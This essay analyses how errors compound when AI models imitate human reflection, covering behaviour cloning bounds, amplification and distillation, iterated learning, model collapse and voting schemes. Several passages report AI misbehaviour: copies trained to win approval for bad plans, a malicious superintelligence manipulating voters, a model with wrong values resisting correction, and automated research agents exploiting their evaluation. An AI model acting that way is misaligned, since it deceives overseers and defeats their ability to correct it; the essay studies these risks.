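Experts who sometimes decide at random, such as a person whose decisions depend partly on mood, are harder to copy. With a fixed total reward, the number of runs needed still doesn't depend on *T*, but halving the shortfall can take four times as many runs instead of twice as many. If every step earns a reward, the number of runs needed can grow with *T*², and consulting the expert during training doesn't improve this in general.

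In experiments with a simulated walking robot, Foster and colleagues varied the task's length from 50 to 500 steps while keeping the total reward fixed. The cloned model's shortfall didn't grow with the task's length, and in an Atari game it shrank slightly.

The most doubtful assumption for simulated reflection is that one of the candidate models is exactly right. Rohatgi and colleagues studied what happens without it. They measured error as the squared Hellinger distance between the model's distribution over complete sequences and the true one, which is zero when the two are the same. They proved that even when the best candidate has an error of 0.0001, training with the logarithmic loss can select a different one whose error is larger by a factor proportional to *T*. At *T* = 1,000, that error would be about 0.1, up to a constant factor.

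Changing the loss function doesn't solve this, because the same kind of penalty can affect any method that adds up a loss for each step, including those that consult the expert. One method avoids the penalty but requires impractical amounts of computation. For one simple class of models, Rohatgi and colleagues proved, under a standard cryptographic assumption, that no efficient method can avoid it entirely. No set of candidate models is likely to contain an exact copy of a human, so their result is a better guide to simulated reflection than the more favourable one.

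### Exponential growth with continuous actions

All these results count each decision as either right or wrong. That works for chess moves or words, but a model that copies a steering angle to within a thousandth of a degree still almost never matches it exactly. Its error rate by this count is 1, so *T²ε* is useless as a bound.

Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, proved that imitation can fail much more badly when actions are continuous. Their expert is deterministic, and its actions vary smoothly with the state. The system is stable, meaning that differences between two histories shrink exponentially, both under the expert's control and with no control. The model is trained without knowledge of the system's dynamics or practice in it. Its actions also vary smoothly and depend only on the current state, apart from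 any random noise, which has the same distribution in every state. In some such problems, the error over a run of *T* steps is at least a constant times 1.05^*T* times the error on the expert's data, until it reaches a ceiling. At *T* = 200, 1.05^*T* is about 17,000.

The proof uses two systems whose experts leave identical records. Each expert's way of responding keeps one system stable and would destabilize the other, but the records don't show this difference because neither expert ever strayed in the direction where it matters. As an analogy, suppose two people have kept equally calm diaries, but arguing would cure the first of an obsession and make the second's worse. Neither has ever been obsessed, so the diaries don't show how each would respond to arguing, and a simulation that guesses wrong will strengthen an obsession instead of curing it.

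Both of these systems are stable when left alone, so doing nothing would be safe, but it would be a poor imitation of the expert. In a simulation of such a system, sending no control signal gave larger errors than cloning at first. The errors from doing nothing did not accumulate, however, and by the end they were smaller than those of every trained model.

If the system is unstable without the expert's control, the factor can be 2^*T*, or about a billion after 30 steps. This holds for every method that learns only from records of the expert, including those that use memory or randomness. These are worst cases. Simchowitz and colleagues also proved that ordinary cloning avoids the exponential growth if the expert's data are spread widely enough around the usual path.

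Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025) analysed two practical remedies in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*. One is *action chunking*, in which the model chooses several actions at once and carries them all out before it observes the state again. If the system is stable when left alone, old errors fade during each chunk, and the model cannot react to them wrongly. With long enough chunks, which can still be quite short, the error over a run is at most a constant times the error on the expert's data, however long the run.

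The other remedy works even in systems that are stable only under the expert's control, provided that the system and the expert both respond smoothly. The researchers slightly disturb the expert's actions as they take effect, but record the actions the expert intended. The expert therefore keeps landing in slightly wrong states and shows how to recover from them. Training on a mixture of disturbed and undisturbed runs gives a bound that grows only linearly with *T*. One round of data collection is enough, and the expert never has to see the model's mistakes. On a simulated running robot, this did about as well as DAgger, while chunking failed badly because the robot isn't stable on its own.

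A researcher could try something similar with real people who reflect for a few days. Each morning, the volunteers would get a summary of the previous day's conclusions, sometimes with a small error in it, and the researcher would record whether they noticed and what they did next. A model trained on these records would at least have examples of people recovering from small mistakes, though cloning alone may not teach it to recover. *Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking* (2026) reports measurements of how errors grow or fade from individual states in trained robot controllers. Few states clearly damped errors, and growth was common wherever the rate was clear enough to determine. The paper recommends training recovery explicitly.

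The model that is more accurate on test data can be the wrong choice. In *Behavior Cloning Under PD Control*, Seo (2026) proved a bound on a robot's risk of failure that multiplies the prediction error by how strongly the robot's control system amplifies errors. A setup with a larger prediction error can therefore be safer if its control system amplifies errors less. By the same reasoning, a simulation that predicts a person's single answers slightly worse, but recovers from mistakes as that person would, could end up closer to the person's considered values.

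In *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?*, Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026) compared chunking on 90 simulated robot tasks with a model that made a fresh decision at every step but based it on an observation from several steps earlier. That model did as well as chunking or better, which is evidence against the common explanation that chunking works by reducing the number of separate decisions. What the human demonstrators had seen ten steps earlier also predicted their actions better than what they were seeing at the time. People's next thoughts may likewise depend on more than their current views, so a simulation that passes only a list of views from one step to the next could lose important information.

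### How reflection differs from driving

Only the endpoint of reflection counts, whereas a kart that crashes on its last lap has still completed the earlier ones. This tightens the error bound. If the whole reflection is worth at most 1, a mistake can lose at most 1 however early it occurs, so the classic bound falls from *T²ε* to *Tε*. With ε = 0.0001 and *T* = 1,000, the simulation would lose at most a tenth of the value at stake. With *T* = 10,000, the bound reaches 1 and guarantees nothing. The value at stake may also be enormous if a powerful AI acts on the conclusion.

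The bounds are pessimistic because every departure from the expert counts as a mistake. In the earlier estate example, the simulated Mara departs from the real one on the first day but still reaches a division the real Mara would endorse. An error rate that counted only departures leading to worse conclusions would be lower, perhaps much lower, but nobody knows how to measure it.

A driver also acts in a physical world that follows the same laws whoever is driving. If the kart veers toward the edge, the next image shows it. In reflection, the actions are thoughts, and they mostly change the thinker's own mind, which the model also has to simulate. If a simulated person accepts a bad argument, there may be nothing outside their mind to contradict it.

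If the state is a written record and each step adds text to it, we know exactly how an action changes the state, and the only uncertainty is what the person would write next. The 1.05^*T* result requires the effect of actions on the state to be unknown to the model, so it doesn't apply to this kind of simulation. It could still apply to a simulation that represents a mind as a set of continuous quantities, such as degrees of conviction, and has to learn how they affect each other.

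### The missing expert

The most serious difference is that nobody can serve as the expert in the later stages of a reflection. A human player can look at a picture of a kart halfway off the track and know which way to steer. But suppose a simulated woman has studied ethics for thirty years and now has to decide whether to give up a principle she adopted in year twelve. The real woman hasn't done any of this, so she couldn't answer as someone in that position without first spending thirty years on it herself.

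The person being simulated could read a summary of the simulated years and say what she thinks. But she would be answering as her present self, and DAgger would train the model to copy that answer. With enough rounds, the method would reliably produce a simulation of someone who hasn't reflected. If the conclusions were at what Yudkowsky calls long distance, she couldn't understand the question.

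Cloning with the logarithmic loss needs complete runs of the expert, though it needs no one to answer questions. The 5,000 runs in the example above would be 5,000 complete reflections, each as long as the one to be simulated. *T* drops out of the formula because these records already contain the late states. Researchers could collect a fair number of such records from volunteers for a week of reflection, but not for a century. Disturbing the expert's actions has the same limitation, because it shows recovery only near paths a real person has taken.

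Early records would be enough if people took each reflective step in the same way throughout, because one model could then be used for both day 10 and day 10,000. The left-hand column of the table above relies on this assumption, which is plausible for some habits of thought, such as checking whether an argument is valid. But one purpose of idealized reflection is to let people improve how they think, and the more they improve, the less useful their early steps are for predicting their late ones.

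### Asking the person when plausible models disagree

A simulation should ask the person the questions that matter most while they can still answer. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) describes an imitator that does this. It works in processes that never restart, where a mistake may be permanent, whereas earlier guarantees required the imitator to be able to retry the same task repeatedly.

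The imitator assigns a weight to each of many possible models of the person, and raises or lowers it according to how well the model predicted the person's past decisions. A model counts as plausible if its weight is at least some small fraction α of the combined weight of itself and all the models ranked above it. The imitator takes each possible action with the lowest probability that any plausible model gives it. These probabilities may add up to less than 1, and with the remaining probability the imitator leaves the decision to the person.

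For example, suppose someone has just heard a new argument and may accept it, reject it or put it off. One plausible model gives these options probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and another gives 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4. The lowest values for each option are 0.5, 0.1 and 0.1, which add up to 0.7, so the imitator asks the person with the remaining probability of 0.3. If both models gave 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the imitator would never ask and would choose at random with those probabilities, as the person would. The method therefore separates the person's own indecision from ignorance about the person, which repeated runs of one noisy model can't do.

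Cohen and colleagues proved that the imitator asks less and less often and that its decisions become more and more like the person's. They also proved a limit on how likely an event can be with the imitator in charge if it would be very unlikely with the person in charge, although this limit falls slowly as the event becomes rarer. These results hold as long as the true model of the person stays among the plausible ones. If the true model starts with a weight of one in a million and α is one in a billion, the probability that it stays among them is at least 99.9%.

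One experiment tested the method on an imaginary travel agent who recommends restaurants to three fussy clients. There were about half a million possible models of the agent. In 20 runs of 32,768 time steps, the imitator asked the agent about 487 times per run on average, or on about 4% of the occasions when a client needed a recommendation. No client quit. The proven limit on asking is far weaker. It grows with the cube of 1/α, so with the α of 10^−14 used here, it allows the imitator to ask at practically every step.

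The theorems require one of the models to be exactly right, which Cohen and colleagues acknowledge is often unrealistic. The theorems also require the person to be able to decide in whatever state the imitator has reached. This is reasonable early in a reflection, when the person has been thinking for a few days and the simulation is at most a few days ahead. The person can already answer a question such as "Does this argument persuade you?", and such answers can be especially valuable if the person starts near a boundary between attractors.

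In a long reflection, though, most steps come late. In the earlier example, each step has a 0.001 chance of irreparable failure. If the person's answers prevent every failure in the first 100 of 10,000 steps, the simulation's chance of finishing without a failure rises only from about 1 in 22,000 to about 1 in 20,000. To raise it much further, the early answers would also have to make later steps safer by revealing which models of the person are wrong. They can reveal only faults that already affect early decisions. For example, two models may make the same predictions about what the person thinks this month but different predictions about how thirty years of study would change the person.

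When the models disagree at a late step, the imitator would correctly try to ask, but nobody could answer, so it could stop instead. *Learning When to Stop* (2026) develops a form of imitation learning in which the model may abstain partway through a run if conditions have changed since training. A simulated reflection that stopped this way might give an AI the views a person would hold after three months rather than after a century, along with several predictions of where those views might lead. It would not stop for a mistake that all the plausible models share, because they would agree about it.

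## Errors across repeated rounds of distillation

A model that imitates a person has nobody to learn from in the late stages of a reflection. Christiano's proposed training scheme, *iterated distillation and amplification*, tries to avoid this problem by working up to hard questions through easier ones. The person only has to take the next short step of the reflection, with help from models that have already learned the earlier steps.

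### People consulting copies

Each round begins with a model, A(*n*). In the *amplification* stage, a person answers questions by dividing each one into subquestions, passing these to several copies of A(*n*) and working out an answer from the replies. This team is slower than A(*n*) but can answer harder questions. In the *distillation* stage, a new model, A(*n*+1), learns to give the team's answers directly. The next round begins with A(*n*+1).

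For example, Mara, who has to divide an estate, might ask one copy what each child will need over the next ten years and another which of her past promises still bind her. The copies may answer badly in an early round, but they improve as later models learn from teams that have split those questions into smaller ones.

Suppose A(0) is useless and every distillation is perfect. Then A(1) answers as the person would alone, A(2) answers as the person would with help from copies of themselves, and in A(3) those copies can consult copies of their own. The limit is *HCH* ("humans consulting HCH"), an imaginary tree in which a person answers questions with the help of copies who have the same kind of help. Adding a level would not change HCH's answers, so HCH is an equilibrium, like *R[J] = J* in Christiano's earlier essay. If everyone asks three subquestions, a tree with 20 levels contains about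 1.7 billion people, but 20 rounds of distillation would approximate it with one person at a time.

### How errors pass up the tree

Distillation adds an error whenever A(*n*+1) fails to reproduce the team's answer. During amplification, the person may divide a question badly or misjudge the replies, and even a perfect copy of that person would make the same mistakes. The copies may also receive subquestions unlike any they were trained on.

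Suppose distillation spoils an answer the team got right with probability ε = 0.001. Suppose also that each question has three subquestions, and that one wrong reply always makes the whole answer wrong. The error rate for questions with a given number of levels is then at most three times the rate one level down, plus ε, which is the earlier error recursion with *L* = 3. The error rate is 0.001 for questions the person can answer alone, and the bound rises to 0.004, 0.013 and 0.04 for questions with two, three and four levels. The bound reaches 0.36 at six levels and exceeds 1 at seven.

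If only one wrong reply in five leads to a wrong answer, because the person notices the rest or doesn't depend on them, *L* falls to 3 × 0.2 = 0.6. The error rate then never exceeds 0.0025, however deep the tree. With three subquestions, errors compound if more than one wrong reply in three leads to a wrong answer. Christiano's *reliability amplification* is meant to keep the proportion below that threshold by having several copies answer the same question and comparing the results.

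These bounds depend on the number of levels in a question, and more rounds don't raise them. If every question eventually breaks down into ones the person can answer alone, each new model can learn those answers from the person again, and the harder answers are rebuilt from them. Questions about values may have no such bottom level. Whether loyalty to a friend outweighs fairness to strangers may depend on what kind of person one wants to be, which may in turn depend on how much loyalty matters. When questions are circular like this, an error can pass from each model to the next without ever being checked against an answer the person gave unaided.

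### The 2018 experiments

In *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (2018), Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei tested the scheme on five small computing problems. In one, a table sends each of 64 items to another item, and the model has to find where an item ends up after up to 64 moves. A 64-move question can be split in half by asking where the item is after 32 moves and then where 32 more would take it. Another problem was to find the distance between two points in a network.

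A hand-written program stood in for the person. To consult the program less often, the researchers trained a second model to predict how it would divide questions and combine replies, and this model helped produce the training data. They had to keep retraining the second model because the replies changed as the main model improved. As in DAgger, the new examples came from situations the current model had created.

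The main model learned all five problems almost as quickly as a model trained on the correct answers, though it used about twice as much computation per question. Ordinary training took tens of millions of correct answers, while amplification took only tens of thousands of examples of how to divide questions. So the process can be stable even though each model learns from targets that keep changing and nobody supplies the right answers. But the hand-written program always divided the questions sensibly, and every question came down to simple facts. As Christiano and colleagues acknowledged, the experiments didn't test whether people can break down real problems. They also provide little evidence about how human mistakes would affect the process.

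### Armstrong's objections

In *Problems with Amplification/Distillation*, the alignment researcher Stuart Armstrong accepted that distillation might add small errors, but thought only experiments could settle how well it works. He was more worried about amplification. An AI may be safe only because of what it can't do, as a spam filter is safe while it can't control who can send messages. Good behavior by A(*n*) on its own tasks is therefore weak evidence that A(*n*+1) will behave well on harder tasks and with more options.

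Christiano answered that a model should count as aligned only if it also judges its successor in a way that preserves alignment, including the ability to judge the next successor. Under this definition, if one model is aligned, its successor is too. Armstrong doubted that anyone could find a property that persists through every round and is strong enough to make the final AI good. Smaller improvements per round would make each successor easier to judge, but they would require more rounds, which would give the process more chances to fail.

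In later rounds the person also depends on the copies for summaries and predictions, and the wording of a summary can decide what the person concludes. A bias shared by all the copies is enough to cause this problem, even if they don't conspire. Armstrong also described how a person might unintentionally train the copies to manipulate. If the person stops the search as soon as some copy produces a plan they like, the next model learns to produce likeable plans quickly, and after a few rounds it may be very good at winning approval for bad plans. The same kind of adversarial selection puts overrated arguments at the top of a ranked list, but here each distillation also builds the selected errors into the next model.

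Armstrong concluded that the scheme takes "a random walk in the space of minds" and saw no reason to expect a good attractor. He was more hopeful about running a few rounds, perhaps ten, and using the result to help people work out how to extract human values properly.

One reply to *Problems with Amplification/Distillation* was that the models are supposed to carry *corrigibility* from round to round, rather than a person's values. Corrigibility here means trying to help the user while leaving the user in control. A slightly less helpful model would probably still accept correction, whereas a model with slightly wrong values may have a reason to prevent it. The commenter admitted that this advantage might disappear on closer inspection. It also helps less with simulated reflection than with an AI assistant, because the simulation has to preserve the person's values.

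In *Prize for probable problems*, Christiano offered $10,000 for the best evidence that his approach was doomed, and he listed errors "amplified by amplification" among the obstacles that might make it fail. Half the money went to Wei Dai's post, and the discussion around it, on the difficulty of learning corrigibility in small pieces. Another entrant, Eric Langlois, argued that amplification easily turns into a search, in which the person repeatedly asks what an action would lead to and how good that outcome is. Such a search fails if there are outcomes the person misjudges.

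### When a chain of learners settles on its own assumptions

Unlike Armstrong's random walk, some chains of learners have a predictable end point. Cognitive scientists study *iterated learning*, in which each learner learns from the behaviour of the previous one, as children learn a language from people who once learned it themselves. In *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents*, Griffiths and Kalish (2007) worked out where such a chain ends up.

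In Griffiths and Kalish's model, every learner starts with the same *prior*, a set of probabilities for the possible languages before hearing anyone speak. The learner hears some examples, updates the probabilities by Bayes' rule, picks a language at random using the updated probabilities, and produces examples for the next learner. Griffiths and Kalish proved that the probability of a learner speaking a given language approaches the prior probability of that language, whatever the first learner spoke. The difference between the two probabilities shrinks by at least a roughly constant factor each generation.

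To see why, suppose the speakers of one generation already follow the prior. The examples they produce then have the distribution the next learner expects. Updating on such examples returns the prior on average, so the next generation follows the prior too. From any other starting point, the prior influences the chain again with each learner, while the first speaker's examples enter only once. However, if some languages can never be mistaken for others, the chain may never leave the language it started with.

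Each of these learners draws the correct conclusion from its evidence and its prior, yet after enough generations the chain contains almost no information about the first speaker.

A model of word choice from Reali and Griffiths (2009), *The evolution of frequency distributions*, can be used to calculate how fast repeated distillation pulls judgments toward a model's prior. Suppose a woman thinks people should keep a costly promise in 80% of hard cases. A model learns from 90 of her verdicts, and its prior counts as 10 more, five for keeping the promise and five for breaking it. If *x* of her 90 verdicts favour keeping it, the model's average estimate is (*x* + 5)/100. With 72 such verdicts, the estimate is 0.77. Its distance from the prior's mean of 0.5 is 0.27, compared with 0.3 for the woman's own rate, a ratio of 90/(90 + 10) = 0.9.

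The next model receives 90 verdicts from this one and none from the woman, so the expected distance from 0.5 is again multiplied by 0.9. After 10 rounds the expected estimate is about 0.6. After 50 rounds only 0.9^50, or about 0.5%, of the original distance remains, and the expected estimate is 0.5015. By then the reflection has reached an equilibrium, as an observer might conclude from seeing the answers settle down, but that equilibrium is the model's prior. Individual chains still vary, typically by about 0.15 on either side of 0.5, but their positions have almost nothing to do with the woman's verdicts.

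More data per round slows the loss. To keep 95% of the difference after 50 rounds, each model would need about 9,700 verdicts from the previous model. A test of a single round might not reveal the problem, since an estimate of 0.77 is close to 0.8. In experiments with people who learned competing names for objects, Reali and Griffiths saw no preference for consistent naming in one generation of learners, but a very clear one after a few generations. Kalish, Griffiths and Lewandowsky (2007) confirmed with human learners that a chain settles on the assumptions people bring to the task. Their participants passed on a relationship between two quantities, and within a few generations the chains reached a rising straight line, whatever the first person saw.

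The outcome can be more extreme if learners always choose the most probable hypothesis rather than picking at random. Griffiths and Kalish analysed a choice between two languages in which each learner hears a single example. Suppose the languages agree in half of situations and 5% of examples are wrong. If learners pick at random, a language with a prior probability of 60% ends up with 60% of the speakers. If they always pick the most probable language, the same language ends up with about 95%. A prior of 51% would give the same result, so a slight preference in the model can become a nearly universal conclusion.

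Amplification differs from these chains because the person takes part in every round. How much this helps depends on what the person does. If they divide the questions, check the replies and reject the bad ones, each round adds information about the person. If they mostly approve what the copies suggest, the scheme is close to a chain of models learning from models.

### Model collapse and keeping the original data

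Training language models on the output of earlier models is a large-scale version of iterated learning. Shumailov and colleagues reported in *Nature* in 2024 that it leads to *model collapse*, in which rare kinds of output disappear, variety decreases, and the remaining output becomes increasingly degenerate.

*Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) lists three sources of error that add up over the generations. A finite sample misrepresents the distribution it comes from, a model may be unable to represent that distribution exactly, and training may not find the best model available. Sampling alone can lose rare opinions. If a person gives an answer once in a thousand times, a sample of 1,000 answers has a 37% chance of not containing it. A model trained on such a sample may never give that answer, and then no later model can learn it. In reflection, the lost answer could be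 a rare doubt that would eventually change the person's mind.

Also in 2024, Gerstgrasser and colleagues found that the error stays bounded if each generation's data are added to the original data instead of replacing them. *Context Collapse* (2026) proves that for linear regression, the fitting of a straight line or its higher-dimensional equivalent, the expected error stays below a fixed ceiling if all the data are kept. It also proves that the error grows without limit if each model learns only from the latest model's output.

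Estimating an average shows why the error has a ceiling when batches accumulate. If each batch instead replaces the last, every round adds a sampling error of the same typical size, so after 100 rounds the total error is typically √100 = 10 times as large as after the first. If the batches accumulate, the second batch is half of the data and moves the estimate by half its sampling error, the third moves it by a third, and so on. The sum of the squared fractions, 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …, never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64, so the typical error never exceeds √1.64, or about 1.3, times the error of a model that learned from the real data alone.

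This protection is weaker against bias. Suppose the first batch is real and every later one adds the same shift. After 100 rounds the estimate has moved by about 4.2 times that shift, compared with 99 times under replacement, and it keeps moving, though more slowly each round.

Keeping the original data also prevents the woman's verdicts from losing their influence on the promise-keeping chain. If each model is trained on her 90 verdicts and 90 from the previous model, the expected estimate stays at 0.77 however long the chain runs. A single model trained only on her verdicts would give the same estimate, so further rounds don't make it any worse.

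Later work has clarified when repeated training causes collapse. *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026) cites results that stability depends on how good the first model is, how much real data remains and how the sample size changes, so repeated training doesn't cause collapse by itself. *Recursively Trained Diffusion Models* (2026) describes mixed results from training on both real and generated data. In some studies a small share of generated data does serious harm, while in others the mixture avoids collapse completely or even improves the model. According to *Can Generative Artificial Intelligence Survive Data Contamination?* (2026), checking the generated data well enough can also reduce the damage.

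Adding fresh real data in every round works much like a contraction. If a tenth of the data is real, *L* is 0.9 for a simple average, so when each round adds the same error, the total levels off at ten times that error. Real models can do worse than this simple average. In *Quantifying Error Propagation and Model Collapse in Diffusion Models* (2026), a diffusion model, a type used to generate images, kept spreading further beyond the true distribution even when a tenth of the data in each round was fresh and real.

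In simulated reflection, the original data describe the person before reflecting, and reflection is supposed to change their answers. Data that keep the model near the old answers therefore hinder good changes as well as errors. It would be better to keep records of how the person breaks questions into parts and judges replies, since these habits can remain valid while the conclusions change, at least until the person learns to think in new ways.

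Early rounds can also look misleadingly good. In *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) trained two language models on their own output for ten generations of 50,000 passages each. Every generation started from the same base model, so only the text carried changes forward. The researchers measured how closely similarity in sentence structure followed similarity in meaning. This score rose to 0.47 by the third generation, then fell to 0.31 by the tenth. It also rose and fell when the first texts were already artificially regular, so the early rise wasn't just the removal of noise.

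Keeping only the 70% of each generation's passages that a separate model rated as most informative, consistent and easy to summarize prevented the decline, but discarding a random 30% didn't. Passages about fictional people or ordinary facts are fairly easy to rate this way. To rate a simulated person's moral conclusions, the filter would need its own standard of good reflection, and Guo and colleagues' result gives no reason to think a filter with the wrong standard would help.

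### Random and systematic mistakes in training

In *Training a tiny SupAmp model on easy tasks*, Richard Möhn reported that a trained model became more reliable than the overseer it learned from. He had taken the code from the 2018 amplification experiments and made the overseer fail some of the time, to find out whether the scheme needs a separate method for improving reliability. He found the result encouraging but drew few conclusions from it, because the model was tiny, the tasks were easy, and his own mistakes had made some of the other results useless.

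Averaging is a likely explanation. Suppose an overseer gives the right answer 90% of the time, and its mistakes are spread evenly over ten wrong answers. A model trained with logarithmic loss does best by giving the right answer a probability of 0.9 and each wrong answer 0.01. If it always chooses the most probable answer, it is always right. The next team works with these better copies, so random mistakes can disappear with each distillation instead of adding up. But if the model samples its answers from these probabilities, it is wrong 10% of the time, like the overseer.

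Choosing the most probable answer loses information when the variation in answers comes from the person. Mara might have settled on either of two divisions of the estate. A model that learned her probabilities perfectly but always chose the likelier division would never produce the other, so the next model's training data would contain no sign that she had been undecided.

Averaging can't remove a mistake that the overseer makes consistently. If the overseer accepts every argument that appeals to self-sacrifice, accepting them is the best prediction, and a better model copies the mistake more exactly. A mistake the overseer makes on 60% of such arguments can become a mistake on all of them, because the wrong verdict is the most probable one. EleutherAI, a research group, makes a similar point about strong models with weaker supervisors. The strong model could ignore the flaws in its training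 data, but it may predict the data better by learning them.

A strong model may still do better than its supervisor if it already understands the task from earlier training, so that it learns the correct answers more easily than the supervisor's particular mistakes. In work published in 2026, Anthropic scored such models on a scale where 0 means the model does no better than its weak supervisor and 1 means it does as well as if it had learned from correct answers. On a set of human preferences about chat responses, the best of four existing methods scored 0.23 after researchers had spent seven days tuning them. Within five days, a team of AI agents found a method that scored 0.97. But Anthropic's *Automated alignment researchers* reports that the agents' method brought no statistically significant improvement in a further test, and that such agents tend to exploit features of the models and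 data they are given. The agents also needed a score to improve, and scoring a model of someone's considered values in the same way would require knowing the correct values in advance.

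## Combining and voting to reduce failures

If one bad decision makes the whole answer bad, a team that combines ten decisions, each with a 1% chance of being bad, fails almost 10% of the time. A second team that combines ten answers of that quality fails 63% of the time, and a third level makes failure practically certain. Christiano pointed out in 2016 that repeated amplification could make failures this common even for an agent whose failure rate started out extremely small. He proposed alternating amplification with reliability amplification, which slightly reduces capability but makes failures much rarer.

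### Three agents and a vote

Engineers can make an unreliable computation reliable by running it three times and taking the majority result. If each run fails independently with probability ε, the majority can be wrong only when at least two runs fail, which has a probability of

*3ε²(1 − ε) + ε³ = 3ε² − 2ε³*

An error rate of 0.01 falls to about 0.0003.

Suppose each round of amplification takes such a vote on every decision and then combines ten of the results. The new error rate is about 10 × 3ε² = 30ε², which is smaller than ε only if ε is below roughly 1/30. If the error rate starts at 1%, three rounds reduce it to about 0.0002%. If it starts at 5%, it rises to 7%, 13%, 39% and 98% over four rounds.

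Voting on small pieces works better than voting on finished answers. If three teams each combine ten decisions, each with error rate ε, and then vote on the results, the final error rate is about 3 × (10ε)² = 300ε², which is lower than ε only if ε is below roughly 1/300.

Counting identical answers doesn't work for open-ended questions, because three agents will rarely propose the same thing. In Christiano's version, the three agents talk for a while and each proposes an action. They then vote for all the proposals they approve of, and the proposal with the most approvals wins, with ties broken at random. Two bad agents would probably ruin the outcome, but the chance of drawing two is only about 3ε². The chance of drawing one is about 3ε. If the group then picked a proposal at random, the bad one would win a third of the time, and the overall failure rate would be about ε, the same as for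 a single agent. The scheme therefore helps only if good agents can recognize good proposals better than chance.

If the bad proposal wins in a tenth of these cases instead of a third, the failure rate falls to about 0.3ε. That doesn't make up for the tenfold increase from combining ten decisions. Two layers of voting, with nine agents for each decision, would be just enough, since 10 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.9.

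Each layer also costs some capability, because agents who argue about proposals have less time to think. Suppose a round of amplification adds Δ′ to capability and multiplies the failure rate by *R′*, while a layer of voting subtracts Δ and divides the failure rate by *R*. Cancelling the extra failures from one round takes log *R′*/log *R* layers, so capability and reliability can rise together if

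*Δ′/log R′ > Δ/log R*

In the example, *R′* is 10 and *R* is about 3.3. Each round needs 1.9 layers on average, so each layer must reduce capability by less than about half of what a round adds. Christiano thought it plausible, but not certain, that some procedure meets this condition. If voting squares the error rate, as a simple majority does, a low enough ε is sufficient.

### What the agents must be able to do

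Christiano gives an example in which a question has 99 good answers and one bad one, and each agent picks one of the hundred at random. If the agents with good answers can't agree on one of them, nothing distinguishes the bad answer from the others, and adding agents won't bring the failure rate below 1%. Slightly uneven probabilities can make the result worse. If each agent has a 98% chance of giving a good answer, split evenly among 98 options, and a 2% chance of giving the one bad answer, a large enough vote will almost always choose the bad answer.

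The agents' abilities must also be roughly balanced. Suppose an agent is usually a friendly human but has a small chance ε of being a malicious superintelligence. A group of three has about a 3ε chance of containing at least one superintelligence, which may well talk the two humans into whatever it wants, so voting could triple the failure rate. Even if the humans reject its worst proposals, the superintelligence can steer them toward whichever of their own two proposals has a flaw too subtle for them to notice.

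Long deliberations need more than agreement on each action. Three agents may each have a good plan, but once the group starts on one of them, only the agent who devised it knows how to continue. If that agent fails later, the others can't replace it. Christiano's solution requires the agents to work out a shared version of any private understanding the plan depends on. In a simulated reflection, the copies would have to agree at the end of each day on what the person now thinks and why, in enough detail for any of them to continue.

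### Errors that all copies share

A majority vote can't remove an error that every copy makes. If all copies fail together on a decision with probability *s*, and otherwise fail independently with probability ε, the error rate after a vote of three is

*s + (1 − s)(3ε² − 2ε³)*

With ε = 0.01 and *s* = 0.001, this is about 0.0013, and more than three-quarters of it comes from the shared errors. With 101 voters, the independent errors nearly disappear, but the error rate is still 0.001. If amplification is repeated and each round combines ten decisions, the shared error rate grows to 1% after one round, nearly 10% after two, and 63% after three, however many copies vote each time.

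An average error rate doesn't show how much of the error is shared between copies of a model. A model that is wrong 1% of the time may have a 1% chance of failing on every question, or it may always fail on one question in a hundred. Voting removes nearly all the errors in the first case and none in the second. On a question that each copy gets wrong 60% of the time, a majority vote of three copies is wrong 65% of the time, and a vote of 101 is wrong about 98% of the time. Christiano treats failures on particular inputs as a separate problem, which he calls *security amplification*. Reliability amplification deals only with agents that occasionally fail for reasons unrelated to the question.

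### When the voting itself is unreliable

The calculations so far assume that somebody counts the votes correctly. The mathematician John von Neumann considered in 1952 what happens if the part that takes the majority is also faulty. Evans and Schulman (2003), in *On the Maximum Tolerable Noise of k-Input Gates for Reliable Computation*, describe his result. A gate receives three yes-or-no signals, each wrong independently with probability *a*. It should output the majority, but with probability η it outputs the opposite. The output is then wrong with probability

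*(1 − η)(3a² − 2a³) + η(1 − 3a² + 2a³)*

If η is 0.1, signals that are wrong 20% of the time produce an output that is wrong about 18% of the time. Further layers of voting reduce this to about 15%, but no lower. If η is 0.2, signals that are wrong 10% of the time produce an output that is wrong 22% of the time, and more layers push it toward 50%. Once η reaches 1/6, a gate's output is less reliable than its inputs, unless the inputs are already no better than coin tosses.

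Von Neumann's construction needed a noise level η below 0.0073. Hajek and Weller proved in 1991 that three-input gates can compute reliably at any η below 1/6, but not above it, in circuits where each gate's output goes to only one other gate. Evans and Schulman extended the proof to gates with any odd number of inputs. With five inputs, the limit rises to 7/30, or about 23%.

These limits are encouraging for simulated reflection because they allow for a judge who misreads one vote in ten. But "reliable" means only that the final answer is right more often than chance by a fixed margin. The last gate's noise always remains in the output. The theorem also applies only when faults are independent and each question has one right answer.

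### Mistakes carried up a tree of summaries

An early OpenAI experiment applied amplification's basic idea, without voting, to whole novels. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) trained GPT-3 models to summarize short passages, then groups of those summaries, and so on until one summary covered the book. People supervised each task without having read the book, judging each summary only against the text the model had received.

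People who had read the book gave a 6 out of 7 to more than 5% of the best model's book summaries, and a 5 to more than 15%. On average, the model's summaries were much worse than summaries written by people. Whole-book summaries also scored significantly lower than any of the separate tasks, because mistakes from every level ended up in the final summary. A supervisor who compares a summary only with the lower-level summaries it was based on can't tell if one of those is false.

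In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, a man asks for the heroine's hand. The rest of the chapter makes clear that he wants a dance, but the model saw only the passage and reported a marriage proposal. More copies reading the same passage probably wouldn't have helped, since they would all have lacked the same context. Wu and colleagues also worried about losing themes, such as growing resentment, that build through hints each too minor for a chapter summary. A simulated reflection could likewise lose a person's slowly growing doubt about a principle if each day's summary left out a small hint of it.

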